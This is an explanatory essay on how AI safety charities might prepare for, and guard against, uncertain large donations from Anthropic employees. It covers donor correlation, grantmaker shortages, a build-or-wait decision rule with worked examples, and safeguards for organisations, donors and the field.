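Having thousands of donors protects charities well against one donor changing their mind, but poorly against a fall in the shares they all own. Suppose 100 people each promise $1 million and each has a 20 percent chance of giving nothing. If their decisions are independent, a charity can expect about $80 million and will almost certainly get more than $60 million. If instead they all give unless the shares collapse, and the chance of a collapse is 20 percent, the expected amount is still $80 million, but the charity has a 20 percent chance of getting nothing.

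A formula from statistics shows how quickly the benefit of extra donors disappears:

effective number of donors = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of donors, and r measures how closely their gifts move together, from 0 if the gifts are independent to 1 if they always rise and fall together. The formula assumes that all donors give equally large and equally unpredictable amounts. A charity with 2,650 donors has about as much protection as it would with 10 independent donors if r is 0.1, or with two if r is 0.5.

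Nobody knows how closely donations from Anthropic's employees would rise and fall together, but the correlation is unlikely to be close to zero. The employees own the same shares, face similar limits on selling and often consult the same advisers, who may recommend the same causes. The correlation would fall if employees sold their shares early and put the money into other investments.

The donors also differ greatly in how much they could give. At the listing price, the founders' pledge and the Public Benefit Fund made up nearly three quarters of the wealth expected from Anthropic. Zvi concluded from the company's filing that the founders would largely control Anthropic through a special class of shares. The seven founders, who work together, may therefore decide what happens to most of the money.

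Adding donors from OpenAI would help only with some risks. If OpenAI took customers from Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation's holdings might rise as Anthropic's shares fell, though the foundation would not necessarily support the same projects. If investors turned against AI in general, both holdings could lose value. On 20 November, when Anthropic's shares fell about 10 percent, Nvidia's fell about 6 percent and those of two other chip companies fell more than 8 percent each. But four days later, Anthropic dropped below its listing price even though Nvidia's reinstatement of its former chief executive had lifted other AI shares.

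Coefficient Giving would be the obvious place for stranded AI safety projects to ask for help, as Open Philanthropy was in 2022. Most of its money has come from Moskovitz and Tuna's Facebook fortune. Facebook's parent company, Meta, earns most of its money from advertising but also invests heavily in AI, and its shares fell nearly 3 percent on 20 November. It is unclear how much of the fortune is still in Meta. Longterm Wiki, a machine-compiled reference site, puts Moskovitz's stake at about 2 percent of the company, but notes that Bloomberg stopped counting the stake in 2025 because recent filings no longer confirmed it.

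The couple also moved a $500 million stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz* page. If the vehicle still holds the shares, they are probably worth far more now, but a crash would reduce the money available for grants.

Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reported that donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation had supplied more than $200 million that year. This was probably more than a fifth of its giving. Berger told Smith that it had already spent over twice as much in 2026 as in all of 2025 and expected to reach $2 billion, which suggests that it gave less than $1 billion in 2025. More donors make Coefficient Giving less dependent on one couple. But if the new donors are mostly Anthropic employees, a fall in AI shares would leave it with less money to rescue projects when the most projects need it.

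## How much to build before the money arrives

Anthropic's employees could start giving large sums in spring 2027, but a charity may need a year or more to find good staff and projects, so donors will have little to fund if nobody prepares. But if many groups prepare and the money comes late or goes to other causes, AI safety will again have more people than it can pay. How far ahead to build depends largely on who pays for the preparations and how useful that work would be if the donations never came.

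### The shortage of people who evaluate grants

Careful donors want someone to examine a project before they pay for it, and very few people do this for AI safety. A former Coefficient Giving grantmaker estimated in March 2026 that 30 to 60 people worldwide investigated and recommended grants in the field full time. He spent about 20 minutes on the estimate and had little confidence in it. If these people direct $1 billion this year, each is responsible for $17 million to $33 million on average.

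Coefficient Giving's recent growth is the best evidence that the shortage has held back good work. Its technical AI safety grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025 as the team tripled, and the team thought each dollar did about as much good as before. If the team had already been funding every good project in 2024, the extra $100 million should have gone to weaker ones. But the team was judging its own grants, and some of the projects may not have existed a year earlier.

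In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a May 2026 post, Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving wrote that a new grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year. He thought that if the organisation hired one fewer grantmaker, that money would usually sit in an account for another year. His colleagues had just extended a job application deadline because too few people had applied.

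Some readers doubted that the shortage of grantmakers was real. One divided an estimated 1,400 people working in AI safety by about 50 grantmakers and got 28 people each, or roughly three organisations of ten, which seemed manageable. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low and that the comparison left out people who would join the field if someone funded them. Another reader, who had sometimes evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million and asked why Coefficient Giving needed more staff to fund groups it already knew. Muehlhauser gave three reasons, of which only the last is a shortage of evaluators: some groups wanted money from other donors, some would use extra money too inefficiently to meet the bar, and his colleagues had no time to reassess the rest.

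A funder can also save staff time by checking less. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), a typical grant there now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Twelve days after its first conversation with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, the organisation approved $10 million to help him set up an AI safety institute. The Future Fund also valued speed, and its published checks did not include asking what a grantee would do if the funding ended. That question takes only a few minutes, so a fast process can include it.

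Evaluators are still one of the safer things to pay for early. If one costs $250,000 a year and directs $30 million, the cost is less than 1 percent of the money. If the new donors never appear, the evaluator can help distribute what existing donors give. After a crash, extra evaluators could also decide more quickly which projects to rescue.

### Giving early and hiring early

In December 2025, Jeff Kaufman, the SecureBio director who discussed clawbacks with Transformer, considered dipping into his savings to donate more that year. He imagined a charity that would receive $1 million from other people that year and $10 million the next. If he had $200,000 to give, he could donate it all in the first year or half in each. The second $100,000 would add 9 percent to the charity's income if he gave it in the first year but only 1 percent if he waited. An early donation could also help the charity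 prepare for the larger sums, and Kaufman knew from running a biosecurity project that growth takes time.

His argument holds even if the large donations are fairly unlikely. Suppose that a given percentage increase in a charity's budget always does the same amount of good, and that the charity will get another $1 million next year without the new donors. If the new donors do not appear, Kaufman loses very little by giving early, because his second $100,000 adds 9 percent to the budget now and would have added 10 percent next year. If they do appear, giving early does almost nine times as much good as waiting. Under these assumptions, he should give everything now if the chance of the $10 million is above about 10 percent.

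An organisation that hires staff because it expects the $10 million is taking a much bigger risk than Kaufman faced. He was deciding when to give money he already had, and the charity could keep his donation in reserve. The employer would owe salaries before any funder had agreed to cover them.

One reader doubted that the difference between the two years would be so large, because big funders such as Coefficient Giving and GiveWell can see new donors coming and should already have moved some spending to the leaner year. Kaufman accepted that Anthropic might fail, or that its employees might want to fund other things. His advice is most useful for donations that the new donors cannot easily replace. *Preparing for a Flush Future*, a forum post, gives political donations as an example, because US law limits what each person, however rich, can give to a candidate. Anthropic also matches employees'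 gifts to charities but not to lobbying groups.

### A rule for deciding when to build

An organisation should build now if

pV + (1 − p)(S − X) > K

Here p is the chance that the money comes, and V is the value of having built early if it does. S is the value of what remains if the money does not come, such as skills and software, and X is the harm of winding down, including what staff lose. K is the cost of building, which should include the good the same money could have done elsewhere.

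As an invented example, suppose a research group is considering spending $2 million on staff and an office. In millions of dollars, K is then 2, and let V be 6, S be 0.5 and X be 1. If the money fails to come, the group is left with $0.5 million of value and $1 million of harm, a net loss of $0.5 million on top of the $2 million it spent. Building is worthwhile if 6p − 0.5(1 − p) is more than 2, which means p must exceed about 38 percent.

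The required chance is higher if many organisations make the same bet. When one group closes, others can hire its staff and take over its projects, but when dozens close at once, the staff have nowhere to go and funders have no money for a rescue. If S falls to 0 and X rises to 2, p must exceed 50 percent. Each group may think its plan reasonable at 45 percent without noticing that the others have made the same calculation.

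Groups can also build in stages. Suppose the group spends $0.5 million now on a detailed plan, a few key people and a list of candidates, and spends the other $1.5 million only if the money comes. If it does come, the group gets only 80 percent of V, or 4.8, because it starts late. If it does not, the group loses only the first $0.5 million. The expected gain is 3.3p − 0.5, compared with 6.5p − 2.5 for building at once. The staged plan is worth doing when p is above about 15 percent, and it is better than building at once when p is below about 62 percent.

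| Chance the money comes | Build at once | Build at once, as many others do | Build in stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −1.2 | −2.4 | 0.2 |
| 40% | 0.1 | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 80% | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.1 |

The figures are expected gains after costs, in millions of dollars. They depend heavily on how much the group loses by waiting. If a late start kept only 60 percent of V, building at once would be better whenever p was above about 45 percent. People who expect dangerous AI within two or three years will think waiting loses a lot, so they have good reason to build sooner than people who expect it in 20 years.

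The training programme MATS, formerly SERI MATS, is a good example of growth in stages. Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving recalls that it began in 2019 with a $250,000 grant to a student side project. Its first group had five participants, and the programme had no permanent full-time staff at the time. It now trains around 100 people at a time, and it reports that more than 80 percent of its former participants work full time in AI safety and security. Its funders could see what each stage had achieved before they paid for the next one.

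*What if the third wave is a puddle* (2026), a forum post from August, also argues for "two-way doors", meaning plans that an organisation can reverse. The writer thought donations would probably grow much less than people expected, and worried about hiring sprees that would end in layoffs. But the post encourages organisations to keep planning ambitious projects, since a plan is easy to shelve.

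### What the rule leaves out

The rule uses a single number, p, but several things have to go right before a particular group gets a grant. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that AI companies' shares keep most of their value until donors can give. Suppose also that, if they do, there is a 60 percent chance that the donors give large sums within two years, and then a 50 percent chance that much of the money goes to AI safety. The chance of all three is 24 percent. If the group then has a 40 percent chance of being chosen, its p is just under 10 percent, which is too low even for the staged plan.

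These numbers are invented too, but the gap between 24 and 10 percent matters. Evaluators and training programmes can be useful whichever AI safety groups the donors choose, so they depend only on the field getting money. A new research organisation also has to win its own grant. It can therefore make sense for the field to prepare even when most groups in it would be unwise to expand.

Very rich people have given slowly in the past, which is a reason to choose a low value for p. Bridgespan (2026), a consulting organisation for nonprofits, reported that American households with at least $500 million have steadily given away about 1.2 percent of their assets a year. At that rate, the $370 billion of charitable assets in Ransohoff's estimate would produce $4.4 billion a year, compared with her $37 billion. Alex Hughes-Smith of the Mulago Foundation, a philanthropic funder, expected a lot of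 new money but wrote in July that his organisation "wouldn't bet the farm" on her figures. New AI donors may well give faster, especially through a foundation that already owns its shares, but an organisation needs better evidence for that than a donor's friendly question. One charity leader commented under the August post that donors had asked him three times in six months whether he could use an extra $3 million to $5 million.

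Preparation can also raise p, because donors may give more readily if they can find trusted advisers and projects that are ready to start. If building raises the chance of a grant from 35 to 42 percent, a group using the first set of values should build, because the rule uses the chance after building. Directors have an incentive to exaggerate this effect, since nearly any expansion looks sensible if it attracts the money to pay for itself.

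Growth can also make an organisation worse, so V may be smaller than it looks. In 2020 GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to people in poverty, went from distributing $40 million a year to about $250 million. The money reached hundreds of thousands of families during the pandemic, but Nick Allardice, who runs the charity, wrote in *The Absorption Problem* (2026) that the growth "nearly broke us". Many staff burned out, and the charity took operational risks that he would not take again.

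Larger groups are harder to coordinate, partly because a group of n people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs who may need to talk to each other. That is 45 pairs for ten people and 4,950 for a hundred. New staff also take up experienced colleagues' time, so a group that hires quickly may get less done for a while. Allardice also cited a trial in Kenya in which contract teachers improved pupils' test scores when a nonprofit ran the programme, but had no detectable effect when the government ran it nationwide. AI safety research may have a similar problem if its quality depends on a few unusually good people who cannot supervise ten times as many projects.

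The rule adds together gains and losses that fall on different people. Suppose an expansion would do $6 million of good for the world if it worked and end one researcher's career if it failed. A director could reasonably think the bet worthwhile even though the researcher could reasonably refuse to take part. The director should therefore tell candidates the odds and let them decide.

The money may also arrive late or in part, and an organisation that builds in stages can adjust its plans. If a donor gives half of what was expected, the organisation can hire half as many people, whereas one that has already hired everyone has to choose whom to dismiss.

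### Safeguards for organisations

A reserve gives an organisation time to find another funder. A group that spends $25,000 a month needs $300,000 for a year's runway, and it can't use that money for other work in the meantime. In 2022, reserves would have helped many groups through the roughly seven weeks when Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist commitments. But FTX's estate could have demanded back a reserve made of FTX money, so a reserve from another funder would have protected a group much better.

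Another safeguard is to hire only with money already received. The director promises a new employee no more months of work than the cash in the bank will cover, and treats later instalments and renewals as a possible extension. This slows growth, and good candidates may prefer a permanent job elsewhere. In 2022 it would have protected many people whose employers were relying on money that had not arrived. Groups that find the rule too strict can at least tell candidates how much of the funding for their salary has been received, how much has been awarded but not paid, and how much is only anticipated. This takes almost no effort and lets candidates decide whether to accept the risk.

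A second funder helps if it can pay for a useful part of the work by itself. Todd estimated in early 2025 that many AI safety organisations got about 80 percent of their budgets from Good Ventures. If a group with a $1 million budget loses such a funder, the remaining $200,000 can keep a small team together or pay everyone for less than three months. In 2022 a second funder clearly helped the Alignment Research Center, but groups that all had Open Philanthropy as their second funder had to compete for its money.

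The main drawback of seeking several funders is the time it takes. Each has its own questions and deadlines, and some do not rely on applications. Coefficient Giving usually finds grants through its own research, according to *AI safety funder bulletin*, a guide to the field's donors. Muehlhauser also acknowledged that money from other funders is scarcer. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, has found several funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its main supporters. The $30 million consists of commitments made in 2025, so FAR.AI may not have received all of it. Still, it can expand with less risk than a group that is waiting for one donor to sell shares.

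Short leases cost more each month but make it cheaper to shrink. Suppose an office costs $10,000 a month on a five-year lease or $12,000 on a one-year lease. The short lease costs an extra $24,000 in the first year. If the group closes at the end of that year, it would still owe $480,000 on the long lease, unless the landlord finds another tenant. The short lease is worth the extra money if the chance of closing is above about 5 percent. In 2022 short leases would have helped groups with offices, but most individual grantees had no lease. Lightcone's experience with Lighthaven shows that a long commitment can turn out well if other people will pay to use the building.

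### Safeguards for donors

A binding pledge would give a charity a legal claim if the donor changed their mind, but the donor would lose the freedom to respond to bad news, including news about the charity. Such a pledge would have done little in 2022, when many grantees already had agreements with a funder that collapsed. It would do more for pledges from Anthropic's founders, who are solvent but free to withdraw. One forum commenter has suggested a project to make those pledges legally binding, while calling the subject sensitive. Even a binding pledge of shares would leave charities exposed to the share price, and a pledge without a date could arrive too late to help.

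Donors could also pay a whole grant at the start. In 2022, this would have made a large difference to the grantees waiting for the roughly $90 million that the Future Fund had reportedly left unpaid, even with the risk of clawbacks. But a funder that pays everything at once has less power to stop a failing project and gives up any return it could have earned on the money. One compromise is to pay the first year in full and place the rest with an independent body that releases it if the grantee meets agreed conditions. This works only if the donor has given up control of the money, because otherwise it could be lost along with the donor's other assets.

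Selling shares early replaces an uncertain sum with a known one, but it can be expensive. According to The Straits Times, Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, each sold about 3.37 million shares around the listing for just over $280 million. At the 4 December price, the shares each of them sold would have been worth about $425 million.

A charity that is given shares can sell some and keep the rest. Suppose it receives shares worth $4 million and spends $1 million a year. If it keeps them all and they lose 75 percent of their value, it has enough for one year. If it sells half first, it has $2.5 million, enough for two and a half years. If the shares instead rise by 50 percent, selling half leaves it with $5 million rather than $6 million. An organisation with salaries to pay should usually accept the smaller gain to limit its possible loss.

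It is less clear that early sales would have worked in 2022, because selling a large part of FTX would probably have made its price collapse. If Bankman-Fried had sold a smaller stake honestly and given the cash to an independent charity years earlier, some of that money might have survived.

In a podcast episode published by Dimagi, a software company, Allardice advised newly wealthy people to give away 10 percent of their net worth in the first year. This would help charities much more than a promise to give a larger amount in the 2040s. Most Anthropic employees cannot do this with their shares before spring 2027, but they could meanwhile choose charities and tell them how much to expect and when.

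### Safeguards for the whole field

A bridge fund would lend or give money to sound projects for a few months while they looked for a new funder. Suppose the field has 100 organisations with ten people each, and each person costs $150,000 a year. Supporting them all for three months would cost $37.5 million, less than 4 percent of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. The fund would have to hold cash or safe bonds, because AI shares would lose value when organisations needed the money. Donors could not use the same money to fund other work, and the fund may encourage groups to take more risks.

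Such a fund would have been very useful in late 2022, when grantees needed answers before Open Philanthropy had worked out its new bar for grants. It could have paid salaries during the pause, before anyone decided which projects deserved long-term support. It could not have replaced the income that was permanently lost, so some projects would still have closed in the spring.

Funders could also set aside money for exit grants when they make the original grant, so that people don't have to apply during a crisis. But exit grants produce no research, and people may leave secure jobs more readily if they know they will get help when their funding ends.

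Exit grants also affect whether it makes sense to build. In the first example, the harm X was 1. Suppose a payment of $0.2 million, made only if the money does not come, prevents half of that harm. The net loss in the bad case falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and the chance needed to justify building falls from about 38 to 35 percent. The change is small because the group has still spent $2 million. But the payment could give the people who lose their jobs enough time to find a good one. It would have helped someone in Kettnaker's position plan what to do next, but three months' support would not have paid for his doctorate.

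### What organisations are doing in 2026

GiveDirectly's preparations are unusually practical. Recipients need a mobile phone to get its payments, so it offers them one for about $15, usually deducted from the first transfer. KSL reported that the charity had secured investment this year to build a supply chain for many more phones. It can use the phones no matter who funds the transfers, and it can buy fewer if donations grow slowly. Allardice has also been simplifying the organisation so that it can move larger sums.

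GiveDirectly wants to be able to distribute $5 billion a year by 2028, about 20 times what it managed in 2020. Someone from the charity said in August that it could use around $1 billion in the next 12 months. Allardice has warned that opening in a new country takes one to two years and that checking $5 billion for fraud needs a different system from checking $250 million. These are good reasons to start early on permits and fraud controls, but hiring thousands of field staff can wait until donors have paid.

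AI safety has no close equivalent of a cash transfer, which a charity can repeat many times without inventing anything new. Coefficient Giving is trying to enlarge the field by giving more now. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and developing the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. It said it was planning for a possible wave of new donations but did not know the wave's size or timing. It argued that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money received today is worth more to them than money received in two years.

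Coefficient Giving is in a better position to make this bet than its grantees. It is mostly committing money that Good Ventures already has, so the salaries it funds do not depend on donations from Anthropic's employees. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. That is as much as the Future Fund had awarded to all its grantees by September 2022. Redwood Research is to receive more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI is roughly tripling its capacity with the help of $68 million over three years, more than double what Coefficient Giving gave it in the previous four.

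The risk for these groups will come when the grants end. If Redwood keeps spending at the same rate, it will need around $35 million a year after 2028, and few other funders could pay that. Because people will know much more by then about how Anthropic's donors behave, the groups can treat the present grants as the first stage of a longer plan, provided they decide well before the last payment how they would shrink. A group that waits until its final months to look for new money will have far fewer options.

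Coefficient Giving is also paying for more people to enter the field. *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, by one of its grantmakers, reports that its capacity-building team gave over $150 million in 2025. The main argument for this work is that someone who brings several capable people into AI safety may achieve more than they would by doing research themselves. The argument is strongest for recruits who can work in government, universities or companies. If all the recruits need salaries paid by donors, each one adds to the field's future costs, and a fall in donations would leave more people out of work.

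Kairos, a nonprofit that runs AI safety programmes, had grown from three people in January to 12 when it published its growth plan, and it aimed to have 18 by the end of that year. It was also forming an operations team and improving its internal systems to handle larger programmes. This is sensible because a team of 18 has 153 pairs of people who may need to coordinate, while a team of three has only three. But a sixfold increase in staff also means a much larger payroll to cover if a funder withdraws.

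Some preparations cost very little. *Preparing for a Flush Future* recommends that organisations spend more on legal compliance, rules on conflicts of interest and checks on new staff. These would protect a group's reputation even if the money never came. Better checks on donors could have been useful in 2022. The same post encourages people to found organisations and move into direct work now, and its writer planned to tell university students that there might be many more such jobs by the time they graduated. This advice is fairly safe for students who learn skills that other employers also want, but riskier for someone who would leave a permanent job before finding a funder.

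Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind looks for people who could found ambitious AI safety organisations. Coefficient Giving thinks many staff at leading AI companies could do more good this way. Many of them are well suited to the risk, because an engineer with valuable shares and recent experience could live without a salary for some time and would probably find another job. In 2022, the people who acted before the money arrived included students and new graduates with few savings. A funder that wants people like this to take the same risk should pay them for long enough to find other work if the project fails.
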